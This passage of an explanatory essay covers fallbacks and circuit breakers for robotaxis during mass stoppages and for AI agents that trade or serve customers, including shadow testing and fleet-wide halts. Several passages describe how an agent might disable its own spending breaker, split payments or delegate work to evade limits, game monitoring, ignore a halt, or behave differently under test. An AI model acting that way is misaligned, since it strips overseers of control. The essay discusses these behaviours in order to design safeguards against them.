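| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to clear a street on the way to a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The reports peaked after the suspension because it ended new rides but left the cars on the streets, much as a trading stop leaves a firm with the shares it has already bought. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one lasting 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes how the mayor texted the locations of blocked streets to the company's chief executive.

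Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Many of the cars must have stopped more than once, although some accounts refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining 60 or so, somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

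The disruption is hard to judge from the number of stops without knowing how long they lasted. If each had lasted two minutes, cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours; at 20 minutes each, the total would be 531 hours. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that the company had at first withheld even the number of stops, citing trade secrets.

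### Why the queue for help grew

KQED reports that Waymo employs about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars across the country. That can be enough when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need it at once.

Suppose 30 operators are on duty and each answers two requests a minute, which makes 60 answers a minute. In the dark area, 400 cars each drive for four minutes between requests. At first they send 100 requests a minute, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, and the queue eventually levels off at the point where

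time between a car's answers = 400 / 60 = 6.7 minutes.

With 400 cars, the time between answers is 6.7 minutes. A car drives for four of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.7. With 800 cars and the same staff, the time between answers is 13.3 minutes, and the car stands still for 9.3 of them. Doubling the fleet more than triples the time a car stands still. The figures are invented, but they support the city's demand that companies' emergency plans grow with their fleets.

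Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that robotaxis were also blocking one another, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately can't easily work out which cars those are. For example, an operator might clear a car to cross a junction when another waiting car is blocking the exit.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. His view is persuasive for the evening as a whole, because Waymo kept its service running for nearly an hour after the requests surged. But Waymo needed so many operators because its software waited indefinitely for an answer and had no alternative.

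Waymo has since added an alert that reacts to a sudden increase in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. The alert is useful, but staff still have to act on it. Asking less often shortens the queue but removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the check is often unnecessary. They don't show that it always is, because the cars may have asked for help at the hardest junctions.

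Remote operators make mistakes too. According to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), American accident investigators reported that an operator told a Waymo car to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. An operator with a long queue of similar requests may start to approve them by habit, as Citigroup's trader did with the pop-ups.

### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" but didn't identify what failed (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some of the cars stood on overpasses and elevated roads, according to Gioino (2026). One passenger told City News Service that he had spent nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides (*Baidu's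 Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). The car's emergency button didn't help him. Another passenger, quoted by The Republic, saw a message promising staff within five minutes, but nobody came. The doors opened, but getting out on a fast road may be more dangerous than staying in the car.

A stopped car can also develop a second fault. On 4 July, crowds and closed roads after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco. Some stood for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. A car with a flat battery can't drive away when the road clears, so Waymo had to send its own crews and tow trucks.

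When heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco area on 18 November, Waymo responded earlier than it had to the power cut. It had tracked the storm, and it reduced the number of cars on the road before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. The flood and the power cut were too different for a comparison to show how much the earlier response helped, but cars already in a depot couldn't obstruct a street.

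### When a car should not simply stop

Standing still is a good fallback when the car is somewhere harmless or when any movement could injure someone. It is a poor one when the danger comes from other vehicles, or when people urgently need the space the car occupies. The right response therefore depends on where the car is and what has failed:

| Situation | Risk of standing still | Risk of moving | Suitable fallback |
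|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained impact | A second collision | Dragging a person | Stay still until somebody has checked |
| Dark signals across a district | A blocked junction | A collision while crossing | Take turns with other traffic, then park outside the lane |
| Main computer fails on a fast road | A collision from behind | Steering without full sensors | Slow down and reach the hard shoulder under a backup system |
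| Fire engine behind the car | A delayed rescue | A minor collision at low speed | Move aside, or let the crew move the car |

A graded fallback moves down a series of such responses as conditions worsen. Each response has to work with whatever is still functioning. The backup for a failed main computer can't depend on that computer, and a car that loses its mobile connection can't wait for a remote operator. The car could keep a recently calculated path to the roadside in a separate, simpler controller, which would need its own sensors to detect anything that had since moved into the way. After an impact, the rule against moving must take priority over that path, or the controller could repeat what happened at Cruise.

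The company needs a breaker for the whole fleet as well as one for each car. It could measure the average wait for a remote answer in each district and automatically stop sending new cars there when the wait exceeds one minute. If the wait reached two minutes, cars already in the district could finish their rides and park out of traffic. This would sometimes take taxis away from people who need them during a minor power cut, though the first step would affect them little because it only stops more cars from arriving. Waymo restored service in a similarly gradual way after the December power cut, resuming the next day except in areas that were still without power.

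Some cars will still get stuck, so the number allowed in a district should depend on how quickly people can remove them. If each retrieval takes 20 minutes and ten crews are available, clearing 60 cars takes two hours. Firefighters and police can help, but moving cars takes them away from other work. From July 2026, a California law required companies to let emergency services reach a human operator by telephone within 30 seconds. That would be much faster than 53 minutes, but someone would still have to move the car after the call was answered.

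San Francisco wants regulators to make companies test their emergency plans with the city, on paper and, if the city asks, on the road. These tests are needed because ordinary driving rarely shows how a fallback works when many cars fail together. Koopman wants proof that companies could also cope with an earthquake, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports. A road test can use part of the fleet, provided it keeps the same ratio of cars to operators. In the earlier example, a drill with 40 cars and all 30 operators would produce no queue, while the same drill with three operators would produce about the same wait as 400 cars did.

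## AI agents that trade, serve customers and change records

Like a driverless car, an AI agent that issues refunds or trades shares changes the situation it faces next with each action. The agent runs a language model in a loop, in which the model plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and plans the next one. It acts by calling tools, which are programs that look up an order, send a payment or change an address. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the record of these steps a trajectory. A trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, and an early misunderstanding may not become visible until the end.

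### Why blocked actions need invented replies

A credit model in shadow mode needs only the application to return its one decision, but an agent needs a reply to every tool call it makes. In shadow mode the agent can read real data but must not write any, so the developer has to block each call that would change something and return a simulated reply.

Suppose a bank runs an agent in shadow mode on a customer's report of a lost card. The agent finds that the card is active and sends a request to cancel it. The shadow system blocks the request but returns "cancelled". Before ordering a new card, the agent checks the old one again and finds it still active in the real record. The agent may then repeat the request or hand the case to a person, and the log will show a mistake that would not have happened in live use.

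The developer can prevent this by keeping a list of the pretended changes and applying it to everything the agent reads later. But the list must also include each change's consequences. Cancelling a card may stop a subscription payment, or send a text message to which the customer replies. As the developer adds more of these consequences, the shadow run becomes more like a simulation, and its accuracy depends on how well it models everyone else's responses. Knight Capital's router would have needed simulated trades for the same reason. Each invented reply may also take the run off the path a live agent would have followed, and, as with the driving logs, even a small chance of divergence at each step means that most long runs will diverge.

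A stand-in for a tool that always reports success is simple but misleading, because real tools also time out, reject requests and return incomplete answers. Developers rarely test for these failures. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7 to 8 per cent of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, speed, resilience and similar qualities, and most of those concern security. They call for reusable stand-ins that imitate how tools behave.

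The staff who handle the real case can also interfere with the shadow run. If a clerk cancels a customer's lost card first, the agent finds nothing to do, and the developer can't tell from the log whether it would have cancelled the card. The developer could give the agent a snapshot of the records from the moment the case arrived, but the agent would then miss genuine changes, such as a second message from the customer. Even reading can have effects, because opening a message may mark it as read and some data suppliers charge for every request.

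Disagreements between versions are also hard to interpret, because a language model can respond differently to the same case from one run to the next. Suppose an agent offers a refund in 80 per cent of runs on a complaint and refuses otherwise. Two runs of the same version will disagree 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A developer therefore has to run the old and new versions several times on each case and compare how often each outcome occurs.

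### Previews, safe copies and live customers

*Safe Rollout*, a guide from the code-hosting site GitHub, describes how to give an automated workflow more freedom in steps. The workflow starts by writing reports. It then previews the changes it would make, which GitHub calls "staged" mode. If a preview isn't enough, the workflow makes real changes to a safe target outside the live system. GitHub calls this step "shadow evaluation", but it differs from shadow mode because the workflow carries out its actions. After that, the workflow may change live records.

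A preview is enough when the main risk is a bad decision, since people can judge a proposed reply by reading it. It reveals less about a long task, in which later steps depend on changes that haven't happened. A safe copy removes much of the need for invented replies, because the agent can change the copy and read the result. It can also expose faults in permissions and errors that occur when two runs change the same record at once. However, customers don't respond to changes in a copy, and the copy goes out of date. If a bank copies its records at midnight, an agent working on them at 4 p.m. lacks 16 hours of transactions.

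GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs later, and to record whether a person or a program made each correction. If another program closes a request that the agent would have left open, that is poor evidence that the agent was wrong.

Only a trial on live conversations shows how real customers and systems respond. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes such trials at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. A new version of the agent first handles 1 to 5 per cent of conversations while staff watch the share of customers who solve their problem without a human, a satisfaction score, the share of conversations passed to staff, and the error rate.

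| Method | What the agent can change | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Nothing | Proposed actions that look wrong | Effects of those actions on later steps |
| Safe copy | Records in the copy | Faults in writing, permissions and simultaneous changes | Customers' responses and recent changes to live records |
| Live share of 1 to 5 per cent | Real records of a few customers | Real replies from tools and customers | Rare faults, and errors that the chosen measures don't count |

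One of Nubank's agents answers questions about bank cards that haven't arrived. The bank tried ten versions with customers, starting each with 1 per cent of them, and used offline tests to exclude weak versions. Compared with an earlier agent that could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff, satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points and the share of customers who needed no human rose by 29 points. Satisfaction was still 10 points lower than with the bank's expert staff.

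These measures have to be read together, because an agent can raise satisfaction by passing difficult cases to people, as Gupta and colleagues point out. It can also raise satisfaction by making mistakes in customers' favour. An unjustified refund, for example, would probably raise the score without a transfer, so a bank should also have staff check a random sample of completed actions.

A trial on a small share of conversations can take a long time to expose a rare error. About 3,000 cases are needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a mistake that occurs once in 1,000. If customers start 20,000 conversations a day, that takes 15 days when the trial covers 1 per cent of them and three days when it covers 5 per cent.

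Offline tests are faster but less reliable. At Nubank, other language models grade the agent's conversations, and the versions that failed fewer of these tests did better with customers, which is a good reason to use the tests to exclude weak versions. But the grader for the agent's checks of delivery data agreed with experts in only 73 per cent of cases, even after the team optimised the grader's instructions.

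Giving an agent only a share of live traffic limits how many customers it can harm, but not how much it can harm each one. A bank also needs to limit what a single action can do and make actions safe to repeat. Nubank requires the second safeguard because a model may retry a call after an unclear reply. For example, if each card order carries a unique number, the system can send just one card even if the agent places the order several times.

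### What a shadow run added to sandbox tests

*Governed Capability Evolution*, the study in which unstable retries appeared only in shadow mode, also estimates how much a shadow run adds to tests in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The researchers simulated a robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each skill, they prepared six sound new versions and eight faulty ones, 42 in all. The faults were incompatible inputs or outputs, wider permissions, less stable behaviour and poorer recovery after a failure. A new version first ran alone in the sandbox under disturbances such as noise and delays, then in shadow mode beside the version in use.

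Across five repetitions with different random numbers, the sandbox accounted for 60 per cent of detections and the shadow run for the other 40. On average, the shadow run found eight cases of unstable retries, where the sandbox found none. It also found 17 cases of drift from the robot's operating policy, beyond the 24 that the sandbox found.

The 40 per cent is a share of detections, not of all faults. One faulty version can cause several, and faults that neither test found aren't counted. The researchers estimated that without the shadow run, the arm's success rate would barely have changed, but the share of activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour would have risen from zero to 6.2 per cent. They calculated this mostly from existing logs. The paper reports that a rerun on five sets of random numbers came within 2 percentage points, but it lists independent reruns as work still to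 do.

The experiment is weak evidence of how many extra faults a shadow run would find at a bank or a trading firm. The "live" inputs were also simulated, and the researchers planted the faults, so a sandbox with more realistic timing might have caught the unstable retries. With an office agent, a shadow run could reveal more extra faults because real records are messier than simulated ones, or fewer because invented replies hide the agent's faults.

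The full set of checks, which also included monitoring and rollback, reduced performance. In the final round, the arm succeeded in 65.5 per cent of tasks with its original skills, 72.9 per cent when every new version took effect immediately, and 67.4 per cent with the checks. The checks eliminated unsafe activations, which had reached 60 per cent without them, but kept only about a quarter of the average improvement. Success rates varied so much between repetitions that the size of the reduction is uncertain.

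Rollback was also imperfect, restoring a safe state in about 80 per cent of attempts when conditions changed after a new version had gone into use, even though a simulator can reset the arm instantly. An agent has no equivalent way to undo a payment or an email it has sent.

### AllPath, a trading agent that revises its own rules

Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes an agent that trades American shares and options at real market prices with simulated money. It has run since August 2026. Each strategy is a file containing the reason for holding a share and the rules for buying and selling it. During market hours, ordinary code compares the rules with current prices. Every night a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the rules.

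A proposed revision must pass three checks in code. The strategy file must be identical to the one the model read, so a revision can't overwrite a newer change. The version number must increase. The revision may change the reasoning and the rules, but not the settings that determine whether a trade needs approval and whether the system monitors the strategy.

For the first two and a half weeks, the operator also had to approve each revision from the nightly review. The median wait for approval was 8.8 hours, and the longest, over a weekend, was 80.7 hours. From the evening of 27 August, these revisions took effect within about two minutes if they passed the checks in code. Revisions that the operator requested by chat still needed approval.

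| Source of revision | Period | Approval | Applied | Rejected | Replaced by a newer draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review | 11–27 August | Operator | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly review | 27 August–2 October | Code only | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat | 27 August–2 October | Operator | 53 | 1 | 3 |

Of the 56 automatic revisions, 24 applied to a second account that mirrors the operator's real holdings but never sends orders.

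The automatic period had a circuit breaker. It measures how far the account's value has fallen from its highest point:

fall = (peak value − current value) / peak value.

If the fall exceeds a set fraction, which Zhang does not give, trading continues but revisions from the nightly review need human approval again. The breaker stays tripped until a person resets it, so a brief recovery in share prices can't lift the approval requirement.

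If the limit is 10 per cent and an account grows from $100,000 to $120,000, the breaker would trip at $108,000, still 8 per cent above the starting value. That protects gains as well as the original sum, but the account's total value is a poor measure of whether the revisions are sound. One of AllPath's holdings made up about a tenth of the account. If a bad rule affected only that holding, the holding would have to lose all its value before the account fell by 10 per cent. A general fall in the market, however, could trip the breaker even if every revision had been an improvement.

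A better measure would compare the account's returns with those from a shadow run of the last rules a person approved. Small trades hardly move prices, so the simulated result should be close to what those rules would have earned. The breaker could then trip when the revised rules fell behind by a set amount, whatever the market did.

The breaker never tripped, so the deployment provides no evidence that the breaker works or that its limit is suitable. Staff could test the mechanism by feeding a false account value to a copy of the system, but the limit is harder to test. A trip would leave every earlier revision in force, and the agent would keep trading on those rules until the operator changed them.

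The automatic revisions added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 came from a single night's review, which added the same kind of exit rule to four strategies. Zhang notes that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, but the figures suggest that automatic approval postponed human review by about a week instead of making it unnecessary, and the rules were in force in the meantime.

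In August, the operator twice rejected proposals for a reason that the checks in code could not assess. After prices rose, the agent had proposed buying chip companies' shares near the market price, but the operator expected the industry's usual cycle to bring prices down again. Zhang reports no returns, so the paper doesn't show whose view was more profitable. The nightly review was clearly useful on another occasion, when it found that a strategy's limits were written as percentages and its target as a decimal, so the limits had no effect.

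Some of the worst faults had nothing to do with revisions. All four live strategies once remained marked as drafts for days, so their stop-loss rules were inactive while every screen displayed them normally. Another time, a broker's system returned a success code without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, which used up five single-use rules on trades that never took place. The operator found this by reading the journal. A developer writing simulated broker replies for a shadow run would probably not think to include a success code with no order number.

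Zhang is the operator and co-wrote the paper, and markets differed between the two periods. The counts are a useful record of one deployment, but they can't show which kind of approval is safer.

### Signals that can trip an agent's breaker

A fall in account value appears only after the damage. Other signals are available while the agent is still working:

| Signal | Example of a limit | Fault it could catch | Weakness |
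|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $5,000 of refunds in a day | Many small, wrong refunds | A busy day can look the same |
| Repeated calls | Five identical calls in ten minutes | A loop after an unclear reply | Small changes between calls avoid the count |
| Refused permissions | Three refusals in one task | Attempts at actions outside the agent's job | A wrong setting causes the same refusals |
| Unusual sequences | A new address and a new card, with no delivery check | Permitted actions that together allow fraud | Rare but legitimate cases |

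The spending limit has to apply to a running total that includes payments the agent has requested but the bank hasn't yet made, for the reason the SEC gave when it required brokers to count orders that hadn't yet been executed.

AllPath's worst loop shows how hard it can be to set a limit on repeated calls. A program it needed for options trading disappeared, and the system tried and failed to close positions 18 times in two and a half hours, or about once every eight minutes. A limit of five calls in ten minutes would never have tripped. A limit of five failures in a row, like Fowler's, would have tripped after about half an hour, but stopping the calls would have left the account exposed. Alerting the operator would have been a better response. AllPath's value limits never block an order that closes an options position, because doing so could trap the owner in a losing position.

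A circuit breaker that trips after a set number of refused calls can produce many false trips when an agent works at scale. If an agent makes 20 calls per task and wrong settings cause 2 per cent of calls to be refused, about 0.7 per cent of tasks will have three or more refusals by chance. With a limit of three refusals and 10,000 tasks a day, that is about 70 false trips a day. This number is tolerable if each trip restricts only the affected task rather than every copy of the agent.

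Sequences of tool calls are the most informative signal and the hardest to define. An agent with ten tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five calls, so most harmless sequences will be rare, and a breaker that trips on rarity alone would trip constantly. A short list of dangerous combinations, such as sending a replacement card to an address that changed minutes earlier, is more practical, but it covers only the frauds that someone has anticipated.

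### Keeping the breaker out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own limits has no effective circuit breaker. It can disable one without a hostile aim. An agent told to complete 500 refunds may treat the $5,000 limit as an error to fix, like a wrong file name. ESMA's briefing doesn't count a block as hard if a trader can override it, and the same test suits an agent.

AllPath keeps its trading limits, model names and access keys in settings that only a person can change. The nightly review has no tool for placing orders or approving revisions, and an automated test checks that none has been added. A revision can change when the agent sells a share, but not the setting that determines whether the agent must ask for approval before trading.

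As well as protected settings, a breaker needs measurements that the agent can't influence. If it adds up spending from the agent's own log, it will miss any payment the log leaves out, so it should use the bank's record instead. An agent could also get around a limit by splitting a large payment into small ones or passing part of the task to another agent with a separate limit. The limit therefore has to apply to everything done for the same owner or task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the person who halts an agent must also be able to find and halt the work it has delegated to others.

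The halt should take effect in the tools, for example by having the payment system refuse the agent's access key, because the model might not obey a message telling it to stop. A halt can leave work half finished. If an agent has taken $1,000 from one account but hasn't yet paid it into another, staff need the full record to complete or reverse the transfer. Nubank's agents pass the whole conversation to a person when they can't continue, which would also be a sensible fallback after a circuit breaker trips.

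Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the details of monitoring from the agents so the agents can't game it. That is reasonable for detecting unusual sequences, but less so for a spending limit, because an agent that knows the limit can plan legitimate work around it and ask for approval in advance.

### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

A developer can also stop an agent without waiting for it to reach a measured limit. In 2026 OpenAI paused an internal model designed for long tasks and later returned it to use on the condition that it be monitored. The pause resembled a kill switch because the company itself decided to stop the model.

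Monitoring is a sound condition for restarting a paused model only if it can detect the behaviour that led to the pause and stop the model in time. If an agent takes ten actions a minute, a reviewer who reads the record once an hour may notice a problem 600 actions late. Pausing an internal model is easier than pausing one that serves the public, because the company's own staff bear most of the inconvenience. A bank that paused its support agents would have to find people to answer customers.

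### Halts across many firms' agents

A firm's circuit breaker can miss a fault that the firm shares with others. Suppose 200 firms each use a trading agent built on the same model, and a news report causes each agent to sell $5 million of shares in an hour. If every firm has a limit of $10 million, no breaker trips, although the agents have together sold $1 billion.

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could make markets more volatile in a crisis. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. As a question for research, she asked whether markets might need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

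Market-wide circuit breakers stop AI agents along with everyone else. A separate halt for AI agents would be most useful if it could stop faulty agents while other investors kept trading, much as South Korea's "sidecar" stops only program trades. Someone would then have to label which orders come from agents, and it is unclear how to label an order that an agent recommends and a person enters.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a broader proposal for a future economy in which agents buy services from one another inside a controlled environment. Circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group capturing an unusual share of resources, or the rapid creation of new tools. They could start by raising fees or slowing access for particular agents, and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once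 somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

The proposal requires someone to measure activity across firms. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, so the operator of the environment could add up what one owner's agents were doing. To detect the shared fault in the example of the 200 trading firms, the operator would also need to know which model each agent used. Even then, a rise in transactions might have a harmless cause, such as tickets for a popular concert going on sale.

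Who can order a halt depends on where the agents work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A single organisation can stop all the agents in its own system. Organisations that share a platform under agreed rules can't stop one another's agents unilaterally, so the rules would have to give someone that power. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents, so a halt would depend on the companies that supply models, computing or payments. Those companies may be in different countries and may disagree about whether there is an emergency.

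A dishonest firm could also generate sham transactions to trip the breaker and stop its competitors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage spam, which would also make this attack more expensive. At one cent each, a million sham transactions would cost $10,000, but a firm might still pay that if it stood to gain more from the halt.

A halt also interrupts the work of honest agents. Suppose a half-hour halt stops a million agents, and one in 1,000 misses a deadline and loses $500. The total loss is $500,000. If a halt in a real emergency prevents $50 million of losses, halts are worthwhile on average as long as more than one in 100 responds to a real emergency. The backlog adds to the losses by delaying work after the halt ends. If the agents normally send 10,000 requests a minute and the system can handle 12,000, clearing the 300,000 requests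 from a half-hour halt takes another two and a half hours. Exempting essential work would reduce these losses, but every owner would have a reason to call their agent essential.

Agents that obey a halt could also lose business to those that ignore it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks can similarly make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay more for. A certificate wouldn't help much during a halt, when an agent that kept trading might have the market almost to itself. The operator would have to enforce the halt by refusing all transactions rather than relying on each agent to stop.

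These difficulties are smallest on a single platform with agreed rules, where the operator can identify the agents, measure their activity and cut off their access. A halt across the open internet would need shared identities and legal powers that don't yet exist. In financial markets, the Bank of England is working with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank on simulations of what makes agents herd, and Breeden says this work can also explore market-wide guardrails. Such simulations could test whether agents rush to trade when they expect a halt, creating a magnet effect at machine speed. The results might still be wrong, since Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.
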